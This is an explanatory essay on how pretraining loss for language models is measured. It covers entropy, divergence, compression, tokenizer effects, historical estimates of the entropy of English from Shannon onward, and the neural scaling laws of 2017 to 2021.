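# Does next-token loss keep falling with more compute, and does predicting human text take more than human intelligence?

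## What loss measures, and the two questions

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Such programs underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test a model on text it has not seen, check how much probability it gave to what actually came next, and call the average error the loss. They work hard to lower it, partly because drops in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Two open questions are how far the loss can fall and whether a program that predicts human writing very well has to be more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

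A model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate, much simpler program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and its successor GPT-4o has about 200,000. Training begins with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The model receives a passage and, at each position, uses the earlier tokens to assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training procedure then changes the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns spelling, grammar and many facts, because all of these help with prediction. For example, knowing that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya helps predict the word after "The capital of Kenya is".

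This stage is pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then train the model further, mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers and completed tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant among the things that Anthropic's models learn during RL. Pretraining loss describes only the base model, before this further training, and the finished product can be much more capable. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL.

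Developers measure loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, because a large model can memorise passages it has trained on. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a typical public set of 18,523 documents, including books, web pages, Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and computer code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI used a fixed set from its own codebase for the 13 models whose losses it published in November 2026. Public text is hard to keep out of training because copies of it appear across the web. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a comparison of openly downloadable models from the same month, Ivanov avoided this problem by testing only on text from after every model's knowledge cutoff.

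### From probabilities to one number

To compute the loss, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln q(token | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens and q is the model's probability. The formula uses logarithms because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. Each halving of a token's probability adds 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or exactly one bit in base 2.

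Suppose someone's message reads "Thanks a lot folks", and a model that had the earlier conversation gave these probabilities to the four tokens:

| Token | Probability | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| a | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| lot | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| folks | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| Total | | 4.49 | 6.47 |

Dividing by four gives a loss of 1.12 nats, or 1.62 bits, per token. Half of it comes from one surprising word. The exponential of the loss in nats is the perplexity, here 3.07, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had about three equally likely options at every step. Perplexity and loss carry the same information, so many authors call the loss "log-perplexity". The message has 18 characters, counting spaces, so its total loss of 6.47 bits comes to 6.47 / 18 = 0.36 bits per character.

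The loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives to the actual next token approaches zero. Ivanov points out that a base model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be arbitrarily capable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, makes the milder point that log-perplexity measures prediction rather than the number of tasks solved, though he finds it fascinating how well it tracks perceived performance.

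### The part that training cannot remove

A loss of zero would mean that the model had been certain of every token and right every time. With human text that is out of reach, and a short piece of algebra shows why. Write p for the true distribution, meaning the actual frequencies with which writers continue a given text, and q for the model's distribution. Then, averaged over text that follows p,

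loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the true distribution

or in symbols E[−ln q] = E[−ln p] + E[ln(p/q)]. Entropy is the loss that a predictor would have if it knew p exactly. Divergence is the extra loss that comes from using q instead. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when q equals p.

Suppose writers follow the words "She ordered a cup of" with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. A perfect predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives "tea" 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.92. The difference of 0.22 (the figures are rounded) is divergence, and more training can remove it by moving the model's probabilities, q, towards 0.5. Training cannot reduce the 0.69, because it comes from the variation in what people write, p, which training does not change.

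The entropy depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor has. If the woman said two pages earlier that she hates coffee, a predictor with those two pages has much less uncertainty than one with only the last sentence. The entropy rate is the uncertainty per symbol that remains for a perfect predictor with all the preceding text. Any regularity in the text that a model doesn't capture counts as divergence, including regularities that no human reader has noticed.

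Measured loss is the sum of entropy and divergence, and without knowing how much comes from each, we can't tell how far loss can fall. The true distribution is usually unknown, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges, and a language model only approximates it. A measured loss of 0.92 could be 0.69 of entropy and 0.23 of divergence, or it could be nearly all entropy, with almost nothing left to gain. Researchers have estimated the split indirectly, from human guessing experiments since the mid-twentieth century and later from the shape of loss curves.

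### Prediction as compression

The loss in bits is also the size of the compressed text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)", and the equivalence is exact enough that a computer can use the predictor to compress text.

The method is arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. "Thanks" has probability 0.5, so the sender keeps a piece of width 0.5. The sender divides that piece in the same way and keeps the quarter that belongs to "a", which has width 0.125. After "lot" the width is 0.1125, and after "folks" it is 0.01125. The sender then transmits any binary number that identifies the final interval. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and reads off each token by finding which piece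 contains the number.

Specifying an interval of width 0.01125 takes about log₂(1/0.01125) = 6.47 bits, the total in the table, plus a little for rounding. Storing the 18 characters at eight bits each takes 144 bits. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) puts the rounding for long texts at a couple of bits in total, so each bit cut from a model's total loss on a text shortens the file by almost exactly one bit. Conversely, any compressor implies a predictor, which gives a higher probability to whichever continuation adds fewer bits to the file.

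Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried this on a gigabyte of English Wikipedia in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The standard compression program gzip reduced the file to 32.3 percent of its size, or 48.1 percent when compressing separate 2,048-byte pieces. Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed pieces of that length to 8.9 percent, or about 0.71 bits per byte. Training data often includes Wikipedia, so this text was probably not strictly held out. DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed image patches to 43.4 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC.

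These figures leave out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. When Delétang and colleagues counted Llama 2's parameters as part of the compressed file, the result was 14 times larger than the original gigabyte. Reported losses also leave out the parameters, so the loss alone doesn't show whether a model predicts well because it has found compact regularities or because it has room to store a vast number of particulars.

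### Why two losses are hard to compare

A model's loss depends on the text it is tested on, because the entropy of that text is part of the loss. Boilerplate code is easier for any model to predict than a poem. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, objected to the habit of reporting one perplexity for a mix of texts, and built a benchmark that covers 546 domains. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 use different data and units, so only their shapes can be compared.

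Using the same test text for every model does not fully solve this problem, because a model whose training data resembled the test text has an advantage. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public text collections from different years. For this reason, they ranked the models by benchmark questions rather than by loss on any fixed dataset, and accepted noisier results. Ivanov found this to be less of a problem in practice. When he measured 19 models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, the three sets of perplexities correlated strongly. The two results are compatible because Patel and Han varied the training data on purpose, whereas large recent models probably all draw on much the same broad mixture.

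Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose another tokenizer splits "Thanks a lot folks" into six tokens and its model gives the whole message the same probability as before. The total loss is still 6.47 bits, but the loss per token drops from 1.62 bits to 1.08 and the perplexity from 3.07 to 2.11, even though prediction hasn't improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

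The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per character does so, and so does bits per byte, a byte being the eight-bit unit in which computers store text:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats / ln 2)

In plain English text, each character takes one byte, so loss per character equals loss per byte. In other scripts the two differ. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes. The same uncertainty per character therefore looks a third as large per byte.

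*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte as a measure that does not depend on tokenization, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that it can. They computed bits per byte on English web text for untrained models that spread probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so they should score the same, yet with two published tokenizers of the same vocabulary size, their scores differed by 0.88 bits per byte. They also compared 85 trained models that had the same design and training documents but different tokenizers. Bits per byte correlated only weakly with scores on four benchmarks, with correlations from −0.30 to +0.02. Some of that weakness is due to noise, since the spread of scores across tokenizers was only 1.2 to 2.4 times the run-to-run noise, and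 the test does not cover models of very different strength. Still, when tokenizers differ, lower bits per byte means that a model can compress the text into a smaller file, which does not guarantee that the model is better. The safest comparison is between models with the same tokenizer on the same held-out text.

### The two questions

The first question is whether loss on a fixed body of held-out human text keeps falling as developers add data, better methods and compute (the arithmetic operations that go into training), and, if not, what stops it. Loss could stop falling while divergence remains, either because no one can afford a larger model or a longer training run or because developers run out of text to learn from. It could also stop because divergence is close to zero and what remains is entropy.

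The second question is whether a low loss on human writing requires abilities that the writers lacked. A model trained on the work of a million authors can know more than any one of them, and few people would dispute that good prediction requires such breadth. It is harder to show that good prediction also requires an ability none of them had, such as working out in a moment what took an author a year to discover.

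Answering yes to either question leaves the other open. Loss might fall for another decade because models get better at predicting names, quotations and house styles, all of which some writer already knew. Predicting a physics paper perfectly might take a better physicist than its author, but a shortage of data or chips could stop loss from falling anywhere near that level. Strong finished models do not settle the second question either, because RL can add ability without changing the pretraining loss. If a model outdoes every mathematician after RL, that is weak evidence that predicting mathematicians' prose required more than human ability.

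## 1948 to 2016: how predictable is written language?

Researchers began estimating the entropy of written language decades before large language models existed. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, defined entropy as a measure of how much information a source of messages produces. Engineers cared about it because it limits how far the messages can be compressed. The early experiments on English mostly used 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. A reader who knew nothing about the language would face log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits of uncertainty at every symbol.

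Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, first tried counting letters and short sequences of letters. Knowing how common each letter is reduces the uncertainty about the next letter to 4.03 bits. Knowing the previous letter as well reduces it to 3.32 bits, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.1. Counting fails soon after that, because each further letter of context multiplies the number of possible contexts by 27. There are about 200 trillion possible ten-letter contexts, most of which no one has ever written. Shannon needed a predictor that already knew the longer patterns of English, so he used a human reader.

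### Shannon's guessing game

In the simplest version, a person guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, learns the correct letter, and then guesses the next. On one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

Shannon then replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash. An exact copy of the subject could restore the passage from the dashes and the remaining letters by making the same guesses. The dashes and letters therefore carry the same information as the original text, and the subject acts as the model in a compression program.

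In a second version, which yields more information, the subject guesses each letter until the guess is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In a sample of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess for 79, two for 8 and three for 3. For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and the subject guessed the first 15 letters of each. In a further test, the subject saw 100 letters and guessed the next one, and the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

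To get from guesses to entropy, let q₁ be the share of letters that took one guess, q₂ the share that took two, and so on. Shannon proved that for an ideal guesser, who always tries the most probable letter first,

Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

The entropy estimate is a range because the number of guesses does not show how confident the guesser was. Suppose the first guess is right 80 percent of the time, the second 10 percent and the third 10 percent. If every letter had one option at 80 percent and two at 10 percent, the entropy would be 0.92 bits, the upper bound. If the guesser was instead certain of 70 percent of the letters and had three equally likely options for the rest, the guesses would still be right 80, 10 and 10 percent of the time, but the entropy would be only 0.3 × log₂ 3 = 0.48 bits, the lower bound.

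Shannon estimated the entropy at about one bit per letter when the previous 100 letters are known, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits. He expected it to fall further once the structure of whole paragraphs and chapters was included, but warned that the estimates would also become more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

Shannon's upper bound holds however badly the subject guesses, but the proof of his lower bound requires an ideal guesser. For example, a run of digits from deep inside π has zero entropy for anyone who recognises it and can calculate the next digit. Someone who doesn't recognise it can only guess at random among ten digits, and the formula then gives a lower bound of 3.32 bits. Shannon knew of this problem. His rough calculations suggested that the slack in the formula more than made up for human error, but he did not prove it.

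### Betting instead of guessing

Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, asked subjects to bet. A subject starts with one dollar and divides it among the 27 symbols, at odds that pay 27 times the stake on the symbol that comes next. Someone who put a fraction b of the money on that symbol now has 27b dollars to bet on the following one. If S is the money after n symbols, the estimate is

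entropy estimate = (1 − (1/n) × log₂₇ S) × log₂ 27

S is the product of all the factors 27b, so the formula simplifies to −(1/n) × Σ log₂ b. This is the formula for a language model's loss in bits per letter, with the subject's bets in place of the model's probabilities. A subject who always spreads the money evenly neither gains nor loses any, and scores 4.75 bits. One who scores 1.3 bits turns a dollar into about 10⁷⁸ dollars over 75 letters.

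The main weakness of Shannon's guessing game is that the gap between his upper and lower bounds on entropy generally remains, however many guesses he collects. Betting fixes this because the size of a bet directly shows how confident the bettor is. If a bettor knew the true probabilities of English, their estimate would converge on the entropy. Nobody knows those probabilities, and any other bettor's estimate converges on an upper bound, as Cover and King point out.

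Twelve subjects bet on the same 75 letters from a Jefferson biography, and their scores ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. Because the text was the same for everyone, at least 0.6 bits of the worst score came from the bettor rather than the text, apart from luck over so short a passage. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report that a weighted average of all the subjects' betting schemes scored 1.25 bits, better than any individual. They also quote Cover and King, who called Shannon's lower bound a "lower bound to an upper bound".

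### Computers and crowds

Computers made it possible to test predictions on far more text. For *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM built a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. They counted word sequences in 583 million words of news reports, parliamentary proceedings, office correspondence and other text. Many three-word sequences are too rare to count reliably, so the model blends their frequencies with those of word pairs and single words.

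The test text was the Brown Corpus, about six million characters from 500 documents printed in 1961. The model scored 1.75 bits per character. Predicting the words accounted for 1.61 of those bits, and spelling out unknown words, capitals and spacing accounted for the rest. Brown and colleagues presented this as an upper bound and invited others to beat it. They called the trigram idea "almost moronic" because it ignores meaning and all grammar beyond a few words. They thought people could probably do better.

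The common view was that humans predicted text better than machines. In a note on work from 1996, Kontoyiannis asked what made humans so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy. Teahan and Cleary suspected that much of the gap came from unequal tests. The IBM model had to predict 95 characters, including capitals and punctuation, while human subjects had only 27. The human subjects had also read English all their lives, whereas many compression programs began each test with no knowledge of the language.

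Teahan and Cleary used a method called prediction by partial matching, which counts what has followed each short string of characters. On the last chapter of *Jefferson the Virginian*, reduced to 27 symbols, a program with no prior training scored 2.40 bits. Training on the rest of Malone's six-volume work on Jefferson lowered the score to 1.60. Treating common letter pairs as single symbols lowered it to 1.49, and adding Jefferson's own writings to the training text lowered it to 1.46. Some of the improvement came from learning English in general rather than from familiarity with Malone and Jefferson, because the untrained program had to learn English from the chapter alone. Training on unrelated text also helped, but Teahan and Cleary found that it would take much more of it to do as well.

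The human figures had a different weakness, their small sample size. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019), Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii say that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated the guessing game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. (They also tried betting, but most subjects gave up.) The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits, at the 70th character. Extending a fitted curve to unlimited context gave about 1.4 bits for all the sessions together and 1.22 for the best 1,000.

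Ren and colleagues also found that small samples give estimates that are too low. Random sets of 100 sessions averaged 1.34 bits, while sets of 1,000 averaged 1.41, because a small sample misses many of the rare surprises that add to entropy. Shannon had 100 predictions at each length, so his 1.3 may have been too low as an upper bound for his own subject. The figure of 1.22 may also be too low because of how Ren and colleagues selected sessions. They chose the best ones because entropy concerns the best possible prediction, but choosing by score also favours easy sentences, lucky guesses and anyone who looked up the answer, which the experiment could not prevent.

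### Compression as a test of intelligence

In the late 1990s, Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, argued that if people predict text better than programs do, a program's prediction score might show how close it is to human intelligence. Suppose a program could calculate the probability of every reply a person might give at each point in a conversation. If it chose its replies at random according to those probabilities, it would pass the Turing test, because a judge conversing with it in writing could not distinguish it from a person. Prediction is equivalent to compression, so Mahoney proposed text compression as a test that needs no judges and gives the same result every time.

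The target for language models was the human score, which remained uncertain. Mahoney tried to narrow Shannon's range by running the guessing game with a language model, because a model's exact loss is known, unlike a person's. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* estimates that the entropy of English is below about 1.1 bits per character, a level no language model had reached at the time.

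Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, reached a similar position through his work on mathematical theories of intelligence. He argues that an ideal learner favours the shortest programs that reproduce its observations, and that a good compressor approximates such a learner in practice. In 2006 he launched the Hutter Prize, which pays for improvements in compressing a fixed extract of Wikipedia. The extract was originally 100 megabytes and has been a gigabyte since 2020. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so entrants gain nothing by hiding the text inside the program.

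Delétang and colleagues tested DeepMind's Chinchilla on the same gigabyte of Wikipedia, and it compressed the file to 8.3 percent of its original size, or 0.66 bits per byte. This result isn't directly comparable with Cover and King's 1.3 bits, which is about twice as high, because the file includes formatting code and repetitive entries that are easier to predict than a biography, and because Chinchilla, like Llama 2, had probably trained on much of it. Under the prize's rules, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would also count toward the compressed size, and at two bytes each they take up 140 times as much space as the original file.

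Mahoney's argument shows that perfect prediction would be enough to pass for human. It doesn't show how much of the remaining loss a program has to remove before it can reason well, or whether removing the last tenth of a bit improves reasoning more than removing the first.

### Hilberg's conjecture

All these estimates used limited context, whereas the entropy rate is defined for a predictor that has all the preceding text. Shannon took his results to mean that the uncertainty levels off at around 100 letters. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) recounts that in 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic axes and found that about a dozen points lay roughly on a straight line, which indicates a power law. Hilberg conjectured that the uncertainty about the next character falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of characters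 already known. Every fourfold increase in context would then halve the uncertainty, however long the context already was.

Taken literally, this means that written language has an entropy rate of zero, because a reader with unlimited preceding text could work out every next character with certainty. Dębowski finds that unrealistic, though he allows that he may be wrong, and prefers a weaker version that leaves room for a floor:

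uncertainty with n characters known = h + A / n^γ

Here h is the entropy rate, A is a constant and γ sets how fast prediction improves with longer context. Hilberg's original conjecture has h = 0 and γ = 0.5. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, calls the evidence for 0.5 meagre because it came from contexts of at most 100 characters. Experiments that compressed much larger bodies of text, in several languages, imply a γ of about 0.2. Halving the excess over h takes four times as much context if γ is 0.5 and 32 times as much if γ is 0.2.

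Dębowski also describes a simple model that might explain this behavior. Each statement in a text picks one fact from an endless list and gives its value, yes or no. A reader can't predict the value the first time a fact appears, but can predict it perfectly after that. Some facts come up often and others very rarely, so new ones keep appearing, but less and less often. The uncertainty about values therefore falls as a power of the text's length, while the uncertainty about which fact comes next remains as the floor. In this model, part of what looks like randomness is knowledge the reader doesn't have yet.

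In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested the conjecture on contexts a hundred times longer than Shannon's. They measured the loss of four language models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, at each position in long texts. On web pages the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although much more slowly than the trend over Shannon's range of contexts would suggest. They also checked the text without a model and found that web characters thousands of positions apart still carry a little information about each other, so the decline is unlikely to be only a quirk of the models.

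Poetry was harder to predict and did seem to level off. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether that is a property of poems or a result of how little poetry the models had trained on. They also followed one model through its training and found that it learned to use nearby text quickly and distant text slowly. A better-trained model might therefore keep improving at distances where present models gain little.

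A loss that is still falling at 10,000 characters is compatible with a floor of zero and with a substantial one. The table compares two invented formulas, one with no floor and one with a floor of 0.49 bits:

| Characters known (n) | 2 / n^0.1 | 0.49 + 1.94 / n^0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.49 |

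Between 100 and 10,000 characters, the two differ by less than 0.03 bits, which is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the human experiments. Ren and colleagues therefore say that their data do not rule out an entropy rate of zero. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues used trained models to measure γ and got 0.325 on simple AI-written stories and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles. They assumed that the uncertainty approaches an entropy rate but did not try to measure that rate.

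Cagnetta and colleagues also argue that more training text lets a model use longer contexts, because distant words are only weakly related and weak relations take more text to detect. If uncertainty falls as a power of context length, loss should then fall as a power of the amount of training text.

### Upper bounds on the floor

Each of these scores, human or machine, is a predictor's loss, so it includes divergence as well as entropy. Apart from sampling error, a good score is an upper bound on the entropy of the test text. The entropy could be lower by an unknown amount, because the experiment doesn't rule out a better predictor. Shannon's 0.6 would have been a lower bound only if his subject had been an ideal predictor.

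Cover and King also observed that many different sources produce English, each with its own entropy, so there is no single lower limit on loss for English. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for a 70-billion-parameter model on stories posted to Reddit, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. The loss was lower for children's stories and higher for poetry.

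Extrapolation can give estimates below the measured scores, but they depend on the chosen formula and on the predictor that produced the data. In *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018) extended the trends of two neural models to unlimited training data and context and got 1.12 bits per character for English. They treat even this as an upper bound. By the time Ren and colleagues published their estimate of 1.22, extrapolated from human predictions, another neural model had scored 1.08 on Wikipedia text with the same 27 symbols.

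## 2017 to 2021: loss is found to fall as a power law

Each early estimate of the entropy of English came from a single predictor, so nobody could tell how much a better predictor would lower the estimate. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers trained series of neural networks that differed mainly in size or in the amount of training, and found that their losses lay along smooth curves. Researchers can extend such a curve past the largest model anyone has trained, and if it flattens, the level it approaches is an estimate of the entropy.

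Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did this at the Chinese company Baidu for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model for each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

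error = a / m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, and a and β are constants. This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Existing theory mostly gave β as 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were about 0.3 for images and speech, 0.13 for translation, 0.094 for predicting characters and 0.066 for predicting words. Halving the error takes four times as much data if β is 0.5, and nearly 40,000 times as much if it is 0.066.

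Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. They expected every curve to end in a plateau of error that no model can remove, but they saw such plateaus only in toy problems, not in any real application.

### The laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned to the Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The loss followed a separate scaling law for each of three quantities:

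| Quantity | Loss in nats per token | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% | 9,000 times |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute (C, in petaflop-days) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |

A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law holds only while the other quantities are plentiful. The law for parameters gives the largest model a loss of 2.30 nats per token, or a perplexity of 10. This is about 0.77 bits per character, since the text averaged 4.3 characters per token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute has to cover both a larger model and more training.

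With an exponent of 0.05, a model that starts at 3.00 nats falls to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Each step reduces the loss by less than the one before and takes ten times as much compute. But the loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the divergence, and the percentage cut in the divergence can grow with each step. If the entropy were 1.5 nats, the first step would remove 22 percent of the divergence and the third step 29 percent. After a millionfold increase in compute, the loss would be 1.5 nats under this law, with no divergence left. Any further increase would put the loss below the entropy, which is impossible.

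Kaplan and colleagues also combined the laws for parameters and data into one formula:

loss = [(N₀/N)^(0.076/0.103) + D₀/D]^0.103

N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants, and the data exponent is slightly higher here than in the table. If D stays fixed while N grows, the first term approaches zero and the loss levels off at a value that depends on D. The model then overfits, meaning it learns accidents of its training text that don't carry over to new text. To avoid this, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data. According to the formula, limited data raises the loss of the largest model by only about 0.06 nats when it is trained on the full dataset.

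The shape of the network made little difference to the loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. An older design, the LSTM, did as well as the Transformer on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there is more context. On books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, the loss was higher than on text like the training data by a roughly constant amount, so the two fell together.

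### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues did not see the loss flatten in their own data, but they warned that it eventually must, because language has entropy. They also found that their scaling laws contradict each other at a predictable point.

The contradiction comes from their advice on how to spend compute. By their fits, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on only about twice as many tokens:

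D ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26

The data law gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with D tokens. With this value of D, that limit falls in proportion to C^−0.025, because 0.26 × 0.095 is about 0.025. The loss predicted by the compute law starts above the limit but falls in proportion to C^−0.050, twice as fast on logarithmic axes. At some point the predicted loss is therefore lower than any model can reach with that much data.

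Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the crossing occurs at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text. The entropy of text would then be roughly 1.7 nats per token, or 0.57 bits per character, which is close to Shannon's lower bound of 0.6.

Kaplan and colleagues said that small changes in the exponents could move the crossing by a factor of ten in either direction. Repeating the calculation with the rounded exponents printed in the paper puts the crossing at about 10⁵ petaflop-days and 1.5 nats. The estimate also depends on the advice to increase data slowly, which the Chinchilla scaling law overturned in 2022.

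Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, 2020) found the same kind of crossing for small images and proposed another explanation. A model doesn't usually learn everything it could from one pass through its data. Larger models come closer, so some of the apparent benefit of compute comes from approaching the loss that the data law predicts. Once a model reaches that loss, further improvement can be only as fast as the data law allows. The crossing would then mark the start of a slower decline, at a loss still some distance above the entropy. In the image experiments, the crossing can't have marked the entropy, because Henighan and colleagues had subtracted their estimate of the entropy from the loss and the lines still crossed above zero.

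### A floor for images but not for language

Henighan and colleagues trained Transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems. The losses fitted a power law plus a constant:

loss = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is model size, data or compute. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, the level that the loss approaches as x grows without limit. Henighan and colleagues interpret L∞ as the entropy of the data's true distribution, and the remaining term as the model's divergence from that distribution. This assumes that a Transformer with unlimited size and data would match the true distribution. If it wouldn't, L∞ also includes the loss from whatever Transformers cannot learn.

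| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Language | no estimate | 0.048 |

The 8 × 8 images give the best support for this reading. Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the constant, so the extrapolation was short. The fit to compute put the constant at 602 nats per image, and the fit to data put it at 599. The extrapolation is much longer for 32 × 32 images. According to the fits, coming within one nat per image of the constant would take about 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days for these images, compared with about 1,900 for the 8 × 8 images.

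The fitted constant can differ from the entropy of the data, as it did for mathematics. The answer to a problem follows from the question, so its entropy is zero, but the fitted constant was 0.14 nats for compute and 0.28 nats for model size. Both figures come from a test with problems harder than those in training, so the constant probably reflects how poorly the models extrapolated rather than any randomness in the answers.

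For language, Henighan and colleagues used results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which had up to 175 billion parameters, but could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy, the floor that the loss would approach. A fit can locate this floor only if the curve visibly bends towards it. The language curve was shallow and nearly straight, so a power law with no constant for the floor fitted about as well as a steeper one with a constant. The largest models had also stopped training early, which could explain a small departure from the line at their end of the curve.

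A model can keep improving in other ways after its loss curve flattens. The loss on 32 × 32 images began to level off for models with more than about 10 million parameters. But when Henighan and colleagues trained these models further to recognise what the images showed, errors kept falling with model size, with no sign of levelling off. They concluded that much of the meaning lies in the "last few bits", an idea that the essayist Gwern Branwen had applied to text earlier that year.

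### Why a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid explanation for their laws, and noted that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. Several explanations now exist, but all of them take the entropy as given and address only the loss above it, so they can't be used to determine the entropy itself. They lead to different predictions about how the loss approaches it.

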